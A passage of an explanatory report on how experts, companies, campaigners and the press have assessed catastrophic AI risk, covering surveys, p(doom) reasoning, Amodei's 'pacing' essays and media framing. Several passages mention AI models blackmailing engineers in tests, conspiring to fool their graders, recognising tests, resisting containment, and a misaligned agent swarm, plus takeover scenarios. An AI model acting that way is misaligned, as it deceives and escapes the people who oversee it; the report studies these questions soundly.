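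Narayanan gave more detailed reasons in a comment on Anthropic's figures for how much of its research Claude leads. He argued that handing tasks to an AI system does not automate the whole process, and that even automating the whole process does not guarantee faster progress. He pointed to software, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers, and where the benefit to users remains unclear. He expects the same in research, with AI doing whatever people can specify as a task and people doing the essential work in between that is hard to specify. Nathan Lambert, who writes about language models, reaches a similar conclusion in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). He expects a year or more of rapid progress, with AI helping to improve AI, but no runaway acceleration.

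Narayanan also thinks the human bottleneck is good for safety, because it gives people enough chances to check what AI systems are doing. A fully closed loop could remove those chances, and he considers it a better target for regulation than thresholds of computing power. Kaplan, at Anthropic, takes a similar position. Both sides would worry about such a loop, though they still disagree about how likely it is and how soon it could come.

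### LeCun's objection

LeCun doubts that today's language models will ever lead to human-level intelligence. He argues that they learn mainly from text, which contains too little about how the physical world works, and that they can't plan well because they have no "world model", an internal model of what their actions would cause. He also expects people to design the goals and limits of more capable systems and improve those systems step by step, as engineers did with aircraft. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build systems around world models, so he now has a commercial interest in the argument, which he has continued to make in 2026.

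One of his arguments is mathematical. A language model writes one token at a time. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If a model got 0.1% of tokens wrong, a 10,000-token answer would be right about once in 22,000 attempts, and models could almost never complete long pieces of work. But the formula assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake, and reasoning models often notice their mistakes and go back. They tend to do better when they write more, and the best agents now finish some tasks that take people a week. The formula was a reasonable warning about the chatbots of 2023, but newer models have exceeded the limit it implied.

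His broader claim is harder to judge. Models did badly at designing new evaluations in METR's November tests, which could mean that something important is still missing or that more training will close the gap.

### How earlier predictions have fared

People who expected AI to progress slowly have the worst record of predicting its capabilities. In 2023 the researchers in Grace's survey gave AI an even chance of being able to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, without human help within 27 years. One of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with the help of AI in November 2026. People may have helped more than the question allowed, but a forecast of 2050 now looks far too late. In Field's sample, 42% agreed that AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about, which also now looks mistaken.

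Those who warn of fast gains have sometimes overestimated the pace of progress, as *AI 2027* did for 2025. The scenario's supporters can cite METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic, though *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) notes that the estimate appeared shortly before the company sold shares to the public.

Both sides can find evidence in how models have behaved. Agents that blackmail engineers in tests, or conspire to fool the program that grades them, do not act much like tools without goals, and safety researchers predicted this kind of behaviour years earlier. So far, however, people have been able to stop every such system. Narayanan's point about software engineers also holds for now, and the slow human review at Anthropic fits it well. The Hugging Face breach fits his view less well, because people at OpenAI had the chance to intervene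 and didn't.

### The international report and the companies' staff

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, is the nearest thing to an official summary of expert opinion. More than 100 experts worked on its second edition, published in February 2026. It treats as settled that models have improved quickly but unevenly, most of all in mathematics, programming and autonomous work, and that they increasingly recognize when they are being tested. It treats the likelihood of humans losing control of AI as disputed. Its contributors judged that the systems of the time lacked the abilities needed for this to happen but were gaining relevant abilities. Economists also disagree about how many jobs AI will eliminate, and the report leaves open whether progress up to 2030 will slow, continue or accelerate.

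That edition appeared five months before the incidents of July 2026, and its contributors could study only what companies had disclosed, whereas employees see more. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. According to Axios, those models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop.

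This is a report of what insiders told a journalist, not a survey, so "many" could mean a small share of thousands of employees. Worried people are also more likely to talk to the press. Still, these employees have used models that no outside expert in the surveys has seen, and the 2023 survey reached industry researchers less well than any other group.

### Experts and the public

In most of these debates, the experts are more worried than their critics would like, but on average less worried than the public. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public about 71 things that AI might do within ten years. Each person rated 15 of them. On a scale from −100 to +100, the experts' average risk score was 19 and the public's was 35. The experts' average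 benefit score was 15 and the public's was −5.

The two groups were furthest apart on the most extreme scenarios. These are their scores for how likely each one is:

| Within ten years, AI … | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 |
| considers humans a threat | −47 | −12 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | +18 |
| divides society | +44 | +42 |
| supervises our private life | +61 | +56 |

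The scores are positions on a scale, not probabilities. A score of −20 means that the public rejects the idea that humanity will be destroyed, but less firmly than experts do. Experts and the public almost agree on surveillance and social division.

Experts and the public also weigh risks and benefits differently. In both groups, people who saw more benefit in AI judged it more favourably overall, but perceived benefit counted about three times as much as perceived risk among experts and about twice as much among the public. Experts may discount risks because they understand the technology better, or because their careers depend on it.

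The experts were mostly researchers in Germany whom Brauner and colleagues reached through their own contacts and publication lists, and about half described themselves as well informed or less. They are a different population from AI safety researchers. Their risk ratings are also hard to interpret, because they gave a higher risk score to AI that "knows everything about me" (+74) than to AI that destroys humanity (+31). They were rating the risk to themselves, and probably considered how likely each outcome was.

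### What a stated probability can tell a reader

A p(doom), or estimate of the chance of human extinction, measures how strongly someone believes that extinction will happen. It can't be checked the way a weather forecast can, by seeing whether it rains on about one in ten of the days given a 10% chance of rain. If people are still here in 2100, that will be compatible with an estimate of 1% and with one of 50%. A number is still more informative than the word "worried", which could describe someone who holds either estimate.

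A probability of disaster means little unless it specifies the event and the date. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average in March 2026, with AI contributing about three percentage points. The 21.5% from the Delphi survey is for a far smaller disaster and covers only the years to 2030, so both figures could be right.

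The choice of respondents matters at least as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly reworded version of the 2023 survey's question to the audience of an event about AI risk at Harvard, and the mean answer before the event was 50.5%. People who attend such an event are not typical. Asking more respondents does not help if they have all learned from the same sources. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the 2023 question, and most of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models probably agree so closely because they share much of their training text.

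Modest disagreements can also produce large ones. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if someone builds a very capable system, its aims are wrong, people fail to notice in time, and they then can't stop it. Someone who gives each of these four steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, puts the chance of catastrophe at 41%. At 50% per step the result is 6%, and at 20% it is 0.16%. Asking an expert about the steps is usually more useful than asking about the total, because evidence can bear on a single step. The incidents of July 2026, for example, are evidence about whether people notice in time, but not about what will happen late in the century.

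An estimate also depends on what its author expects people to do about the danger. The Delphi experts nearly halved their estimate for dangerous capabilities when they assumed reasonable safeguards. So a low estimate may come from someone who thinks the danger is serious but expects governments to deal with it.

Finally, two experts who both put the risk of catastrophe at 5% can still disagree completely about a pause, because the probability alone doesn't determine what to do. *The Economics of p(doom)* examines how high a risk a society should accept in return for faster economic growth. The answer depends on the evidence and on how much people value growth and the lives of future generations.

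## How researchers have taken their warnings to the public

Few people read surveys of AI experts. Most people who know about the warnings learned of them from a book, an open letter, news of a resignation or an essay by the head of an AI company. Since 2014, the people giving the warnings, their evidence and their demands have all changed.

### The warnings up to 2023

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its first large audience with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In his best-known thought experiment, an AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips becomes intelligent enough to turn the Earth into them, and does so because its goal has no stopping point. No machine of the time could do anything like this, and Bostrom mainly wanted researchers to work out how to control such systems before anyone built one. Within weeks of the book's publication, Elon Musk recommended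 it and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

Musk also signed the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause on large training runs, as did Yoshua Bengio, but no leading developer paused. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign. He wrote in *Time* that six months was far too little and that the halt had to be worldwide and indefinite.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who ran the three leading AI companies, signed it, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The statement contained no evidence and no specific request, which probably made it easier for them to sign. About a week later the British government announced an international summit on AI safety, though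 ministers had already been discussing the subject with the companies.

### A scenario, a book and a call for a ban

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI a year earlier after losing confidence that the company would act responsibly. The scenario follows an invented company, month by month, as its AI agents take over its research. In one ending the company keeps racing against China and its AI kills nearly everyone, while in the other the company slows down and keeps control of its AI. Kokotajlo and his co-authors backed the story with forecasts of computing power and research speed. They presented it as a prediction for others to challenge and did not ask for a particular policy. The New York Times covered it the same day, and Vice President JD Vance said in May that he had read it.

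Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did ask for a policy in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which came out that September. They want an international treaty to ban the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) that would forbid anyone from keeping more than eight of the most advanced chips without monitoring. They argue that developers grow AI systems through training and don't choose the aims those systems end up with. If a superintelligence's aims were even slightly wrong, they say, it would take the resources people need to live, and people would not get a second attempt. They rely heavily on parables and analogies. For instance, evolution shaped humans to pass on their genes, but humans invented contraception. The book became a bestseller, and reviewers disagreed sharply about it.

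In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the pause letter, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. Tens of thousands of people added their names within days, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not.

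### Amodei's January essay

On January 26, 2026, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay on the dangers of AI, which his company sells. He warned about biological weapons, loss of control over AI, unemployment and the concentration of power. He expected AI to match people at everything within two years and to eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years.

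Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* that Amodei had given most of these warnings before, sometimes in milder language and with later dates. Kahn found the remedies more newsworthy. Amodei asked for higher taxes on the rich or on AI companies' profits, and told billionaires that if they opposed a good version of such a tax, they would get a bad one "designed by a mob". He also said that all of Anthropic's founders had promised to give away 80% of their wealth.

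The essay spread quickly on social media, and most headlines were about jobs. Kahn called it partly a "novella-length marketing message" because Amodei kept citing Claude's constitution, which sets Claude apart from rival products, as a protection against the dangers. He did not think Amodei was insincere. He also checked Amodei's 2025 prediction that AI would write up to 90% of software code within six to nine months, and found that it had largely come true at Anthropic, but that AI wrote 20 to 40% of the code at most other businesses. A Lawfare essay likewise advised policymakers to take Amodei's views seriously while remembering how much money he has at stake.

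Some safety researchers thought Amodei had been too reassuring. He had argued that the pessimists' case tacitly assumes an AI system would single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal, whereas real models have turned out to be much more complicated. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *on the adolescence of technology*, counters with the mathematical point that a system with a hundred goals can still behave as if it had one, because the value it gets from each goal levels off at a different rate.

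For example, suppose a system gets a value of 1 − e^(−a) from spending a units of resources on one goal, and 1 − 1/(1 + b) from spending b units on another. Neither goal can be worth more than 1, but the second approaches that limit more slowly. If the system has a million units to spend, it gets the most total value by giving the first goal about 28 and the second all the rest. People's welfare could be one of the system's goals and still receive almost none of its resources.

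The mathematics is correct for a system that maximizes a fixed formula, but Amodei's observations of real models are more directly relevant to whether today's training methods produce such systems.

### Employees ask for a way to slow down

On July 28, employees of the AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) with 1,134 signatures, which later rose to 1,171. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" for the world to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

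In *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, Stan (2026) points out that the signatories wanted the option to pause or slow down in case they needed it, but did not ask anyone to do so at that moment.

The signatories' main evidence was their own position, since they work on these systems and believed that their employers might be close to automating AI research. They offered no data. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, and Amodei. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years measuring AI capabilities at Google, said the recent pace of progress had been "a shock". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to slow down before the government got involved. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

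Before July 2026, warnings about AI had come mostly from philosophers, academics and campaigners. Heads of AI companies also signed the 2023 extinction statement, but it did not commit them to any action. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked for tools that a government could use to restrain their employers.

### Coxon's resignation

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, says his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

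According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they are under, but he did not call it fake. He said researchers see the dangers and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thought that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such capabilities. He based his argument on what he had seen in three years on the job.

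The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he wrote, and he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. His estimate is more than twice the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, which set no time limit. The estimate is one person's judgement, but because his job is to find a plan, his admission that there isn't one is harder to dismiss.

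Senator Bernie Sanders said on September 9 that he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Coxon denied that his post was a "marketing stunt", and a researcher who leaves the industry has less reason to advertise it than a chief executive does.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Four days after Coxon's post, Amodei published an essay that set out a plan for pacing AI development. He argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and because the agents in the Hugging Face incident had shown what a more capable misaligned swarm might do.

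Both reasons refer to events from that summer, whereas Bostrom's paperclip factory was hypothetical. A sceptic can dismiss a thought experiment by saying that nobody would build such a machine, but OpenAI had built those agents. Incidents are also limited evidence, because the harm so far has been small and Amodei still had to extrapolate from it to a catastrophe.

He proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

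1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models. Banks already work with resident government supervisors in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this step at once, whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this could break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so Amodei asked for the government's help.
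3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

The second step can gain only limited time without the third. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, but he wrote that if US companies slowed by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead. He later estimated that this lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Getting a full two years would therefore require either an agreement with China or export controls that widen the lead.

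### What the other company heads promised

According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m. New York time on September 12, and his rivals endorsed it the same day, Musk an hour later, Altman at 12:30 p.m. and Hassabis at 7 p.m.

| Who | What he wrote | What he committed to |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" | Nothing specific |
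| Altman, OpenAI | He agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" | Outside oversight similar to Anthropic's |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction is correct, but the details need work | Nothing specific |

Berkowitz writes that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but Musk signed the 2023 letter. Altman also announced that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do.

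David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic that night to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt by companies to get rules that favour them. On September 14 Altman replied, in effect, that OpenAI would not wait. According to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman: OpenAI won’t wait for Congress to slow AI down*, he said that OpenAI now writes a safety case before any training run it expects to increase capability significantly. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that something is safe enough to go ahead. Earlier safety policies had mostly covered the release of finished models.

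While one critic called the companies' promises empty, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow AI down. The lawsuit came days after OpenAI disclosed that it had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, which Yildirim (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the consumers built their complaint from the companies' own public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need an antitrust waiver.

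Altman's main promise had narrowed by November. On September 22 OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). In October Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they worried about trade secrets (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

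OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. One of them, Apollo Research, is placing six people inside the company for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but can't request a removal merely because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI risk, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that they aren't getting the employee-like access Altman promised. That seems right, since each assessor gets only the access its project needs, though this is still more than OpenAI allowed before September.

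### Five principles for a law

On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published a second essay. "No one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", he wrote, because a single company that defects can put everyone at risk. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out the five principles he wants in a federal law:

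1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers examine frontier models for dangers such as biological misuse, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government can block a release, and also training or internal use, through a defined procedure.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators with roughly the access of an employee.
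4. A "speed limit" prevents full recursive self-improvement, for instance through a waiting period before a much more capable model can help to improve later ones.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The fifth is the vaguest. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, describes it as a set of capability thresholds. A company could not train or deploy a model beyond a threshold unless its safety and security had improved to match. This would legally link the two rates in the safety researchers' central argument, but someone would have to decide how much safety a given capability requires, and there is no accepted measure of that.

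Amodei also described steps Anthropic was already taking, which he called experiments rather than permanent commitments. The company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable, though safety researchers could use it immediately. It had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It was also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, and had paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

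The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as Anthropic's own 14-day wait. If a company finishes a new frontier model every four months, 14 days covers about 12% of the time between models, while 60 to 90 days would cover half to three-quarters of it. Researchers could also keep using the previous model during the wait, so the 14-day version is mainly a trial of the mechanism. The six-week delay is a bigger sacrifice, because the leading US companies are often only a few months apart.

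### From a pause to pacing

A pause halts the training of more capable models, whereas pacing slows capability gains so that safety work can keep up. The word "pacing" became common in 2026, but calls for a pause continued.

| Date | Who asked | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | No training beyond GPT-4 for at least six months |
| September 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares | An international ban on developing superintelligence |
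| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | A ban until there is scientific agreement and public support |
| July 2026 | Employees of AI companies | Tools that would make pacing possible |
| September 2026 | Amodei | Slower capability gains, with outside evaluators |
| November 2026 | Amodei | A law with a waiting period and capability thresholds |

Few people on this list switched between calling for a pause and calling for pacing. The Future of Life Institute went from demanding a six-month pause to demanding a ban with no fixed end. The demand for pacing came from people inside the companies, most of whom had never supported a pause. When they joined the public campaign, their milder request soon received most of the attention because they were the ones who could carry it out.

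In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they couldn't.

A pause is easier to define than pacing. If a company has promised to train nothing larger than its current model, a large new training run breaks the promise. But a company that has promised a "balanced rate" can defend almost any speed, so pacing depends heavily on the evaluators.

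### Critics who find pacing too weak

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attacks the strategy behind the proposals. Amodei calls this strategy a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts good safety practices and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in that practice. Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being in front also speeds up the whole field.

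Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade, because he considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate". He also complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that good choices can make the risks very small. Still, he supports much of the legislative plan. He strongly agrees with Amodei that states should be free to pass stricter laws than Congress, and that obeying safety rules should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes.

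Other critics want a much longer delay. Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since written *AI 2040: Plan A*, a policy path to delaying superintelligence, which he explained on a Lawfare podcast. Yudkowsky and Soares think reaching superintelligence later does not help as long as nobody can align it.

The disagreement is mostly about what researchers could achieve in the extra time. If a year or two of work on present models would solve most of the alignment problem, pacing might be enough. If the problem would take decades, or can't be solved with anything like current methods, pacing only postpones the disaster. Hubinger's admission supports the critics on this point, since a company without a plan can't know how long the plan will take. But calls for a ban have not yet led any frontier company to delay a model, while the pacing campaign has produced one six-week delay, outside evaluators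 at two companies and a draft law. Those results are small for a danger that some campaigners rate at more than one in ten, but they came within three months.

### Letters, books, scenarios, resignations and essays

An open letter shows how many people agree and who they are, but it has to be short and vague enough for all of them to sign. Bannon and Prince Harry could support the same ban for different reasons. Readers of the July statement can't tell whether its 1,171 signatories expect a catastrophe or only want a precaution.

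A book has room for the whole argument and needs no compromise with other signatories, which helps explain why Yudkowsky and Soares could make the most extreme demand in the most detail. It also takes several hours to read. A scenario is easier to follow, and its dates let people check it later, as Kokotajlo and his colleagues did with *AI 2027*. But a vivid story can make one possible future seem like the only one, and a wrong date can discredit an argument that didn't depend on it.

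Coxon reached more people in one night than a book usually reaches in years. A resignation is simple to report, and the speaker gives up a job, which makes their sincerity easier to believe. Hinton left Google in 2023 partly to speak freely about AI. But a sincere person can still be wrong, and outsiders can rarely check what a former employee saw. Someone who has left also can't change what the company does next.

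The main advantage of Amodei's essays is that, as a chief executive, he could announce a commitment in the same text that argued for it. Altman had to respond the same day. But readers know that Amodei sells AI, which gives them a reason to distrust him. Those who do can at least check whether Anthropic starts training its next model in January or extends the delay.

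## Alarm and dismissal in the media and politics

Within about a day of Amodei's September essay, the heads of three rival companies had endorsed it and the US president had dismissed it. Readers could take the news as a confession by the people who build AI or as a sales pitch. To decide which it was, they needed to know how strong the evidence was, but most news reports focused more on the speakers than on the evidence.

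### How much of the news is about catastrophe

Catastrophic risk gets much less coverage than campaigners on the issue or their critics tend to suggest. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model identified 16,312 that reported some harm or risk. About half of those dealt with harm to society, such as lost jobs or faked election material, and a third with legal matters such as privacy and discrimination. Existential risk, which here includes losing control of AI, appeared in 7.2% of them, or less than 3% of the whole collection. These figures are rough because the model put about 15% of a test sample into plainly wrong categories and most paywalled articles are missing.

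Outlets that a fact-checking site rates as right-biased mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles on AI harms, compared with 6.8% for left-biased outlets. The same team looked more closely at American outlets in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). In articles about unsafe AI systems, right-biased outlets tended to discuss extinction and loss of control, while left-biased ones discussed unreliable chatbots whose guardrails break easily. So readers on the American right have probably seen slightly more about extinction than readers on the left, even though a Republican administration dismisses the idea.

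American news also has a reputation for gloom about AI, which *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) partly supports. Piper and Pearman had language models extract the lesson of each story in a sample from 12 news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, with articles up to September 2024. The North American lessons were more often about risk, greed or scepticism than those from elsewhere. But North American reporters were less negative about AI than about other subjects. About 33% of their articles on AI were negative, compared with 41% of a comparison group of articles that mentioned AI without being mainly about it.

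Once Piper and Pearman accounted for the general tone of each article, the gap in cautionary lessons between North America and the other regions shrank from 15 percentage points to 5. This adjustment may remove too much, since an article about a real danger can reasonably be negative.

Coverage became more negative in 2026. Sanchis (2026), in *Perceptions of AI*, examined 6,006 articles from the first half of the year for CARMA, a company that sells media analysis to public relations departments. Negative articles made up 28% of the total, up from 13% in 2025, though positive ones still made up 47%. Job losses were the most common reason for distrust given in the articles, at 20%. AI escaping meaningful human oversight accounted for 13%, and help with biological or chemical weapons for 1%. All of these samples end before the incidents of July 2026.

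### Events and the people reporters call

Reporters need an event to write about, so a risk that grows slowly is hard to report. Companies supply many such events. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a 2018 study of British coverage of AI in which nearly 60% of articles were tied to a company's product, initiative or announcement.

Letters and resignations give the press an event to report, which helps explain why people who want to warn the public use them. In the spring of 2023, the pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement came within ten weeks. Public interest in existential risk rose sharply and then fell back. Conflict attracts even more attention. Anthropic had talked about safety for years, but its share of the coverage of AI companies rose from 4% to 17% after it clashed with the US government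 over export controls and military uses of AI, according to Sanchis.

Reporters also mostly quote people from the industry. Hanna Barakat studied the New York Times for the first three months of 2024, and found that 67% of the people it quoted on AI worked for commercial technology companies (Barakat, 2024, *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*). The paper usually called insiders "experts" and presented academics and campaigners as sceptics. In Sanchis's worldwide sample, chief executives made up 30% of the main commentators and other senior executives 25%, compared with 14% for academics and 3% for campaign groups and think tanks. (Her summary says chief executives made up almost half, which doesn't match her chart.)

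Most people hear about both the promise and the danger of AI from the companies that sell it. Anyone who distrusts those companies has a reason to distrust their warnings too, even when academics with nothing to sell agree.

### The September calls in the news

The American Conservative covered Amodei's essay within hours, in *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026). The short, neutral report opens with "Elon Musk and two other technology CEOs", although Musk contributed only three words. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, a longer piece combining reports from two news agencies, puts the essay in the context of Coxon's resignation and the Hugging Face break-in. Above the headline, the editors added Trump's view that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns. NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026) focuses on Trump's reaction.

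By Wednesday, news coverage focused on who was on which side. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News, covered the major players one by one. Fortune grouped Meta's Mark Zuckerberg with Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who has said AI companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

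Amodei claimed that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over computers across the internet. Day and The Times of Israel accurately reported newsworthy facts, including Musk's agreement, but neither quoted an outside computer scientist on whether the claim was plausible. A reader could finish either report without knowing whether Amodei was right.

### "It's marketing"

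Quartz called the timing of Amodei's January essay "marketing-grade" because an update to Claude came out on the same day. The article described him as a billionaire begging society to restrain a technology that his own company was racing to sell.

The timing of one update is weak evidence. A better version of the argument is that anyone who says a product could overthrow governments is also saying that it is extremely powerful, which is what investors want to hear. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims about its product and adds only that the results will be terrible. A newspaper that prints such a warning unintentionally advertises the product. Anthropic's jump in coverage suggests that a reputation for caution can benefit a company.

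But the jump came when the company fought its own government, which would be a risky marketing strategy. Marketing also can't explain why Coxon gave up his job, or why Bengio, a university professor, gives the same warning. Some warnings are also bad for business, because a company that says its agents might attack strangers' computers gives customers a reason to keep those agents off their own. The marketing argument explains fairly well why Anthropic's warnings are so prominent and polished, but it explains much less well why so many other people share them.

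### "They want rules that hurt their rivals"

David Sacks made this accusation on the night Amodei's September essay came out, calling the proposals a bid for regulatory capture. The investor Marc Andreessen had set out the reasoning in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed an idea from economics about the two kinds of people who supported the American ban on alcohol. Baptists sincerely thought that drink was evil, while bootleggers got rich by selling it illegally. Andreessen argued that once the sincere people have won the case for a law, the bootleggers get to write it. On this view, large companies will use safety researchers to get licences that small competitors can't afford, whether or not the researchers are sincere.

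This argument about who profits from regulation is a serious one when writing a law, but it isn't evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Alcohol harmed people regardless of who profited from banning it. The argument also applies to opponents of regulation, since Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies and Huang sells the chips they run on. Barmann (2026), in *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down*, applied it to Zuckerberg, who he thinks opposes a slowdown because Meta is behind and wants to catch up.

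### What a motive can and can't show

Accusations about motives are common in this debate because they are often true and need no technical knowledge. It is possible to work out how much they should count. By Bayes' rule, a warning should change a reader's odds that the danger is real as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(warning if the danger is real) / P(warning if it isn't)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, or odds of 1 to 9. If they think a company is twice as likely to give a warning when the danger is real as when it isn't, a warning should raise the odds to 2 to 9, or about 18%. If they think the company would give the warning in either case because warnings help sales, their estimate should stay at 10%.

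A selfish motive can make a company's warning useless as evidence, but it is no reason to think the danger less likely than it seemed before the warning. That would follow only if companies warned more when there was no danger. Many people are mistakenly reassured when they hear that a warning is self-serving. A warning is stronger evidence when it comes from someone who loses by speaking, such as an employee who resigns.

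A source's motives matter most when readers can't check its claims. Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's unreleased models, so they should give less weight to what the company says about them, whether it is alarming or comforting. But readers can examine the Hugging Face investigation and judge its evidence.

### Why keep building it?

When a company warns about its own product, people have a reason for alarm, because manufacturers normally play down the dangers of what they sell. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, reacted this way in June 2023, when he said the alarm bells were loudest from the developers who designed the technology. But the warning also gives people a reason for disbelief, because they can argue that company leaders would stop making the product if they really thought it might kill everyone.

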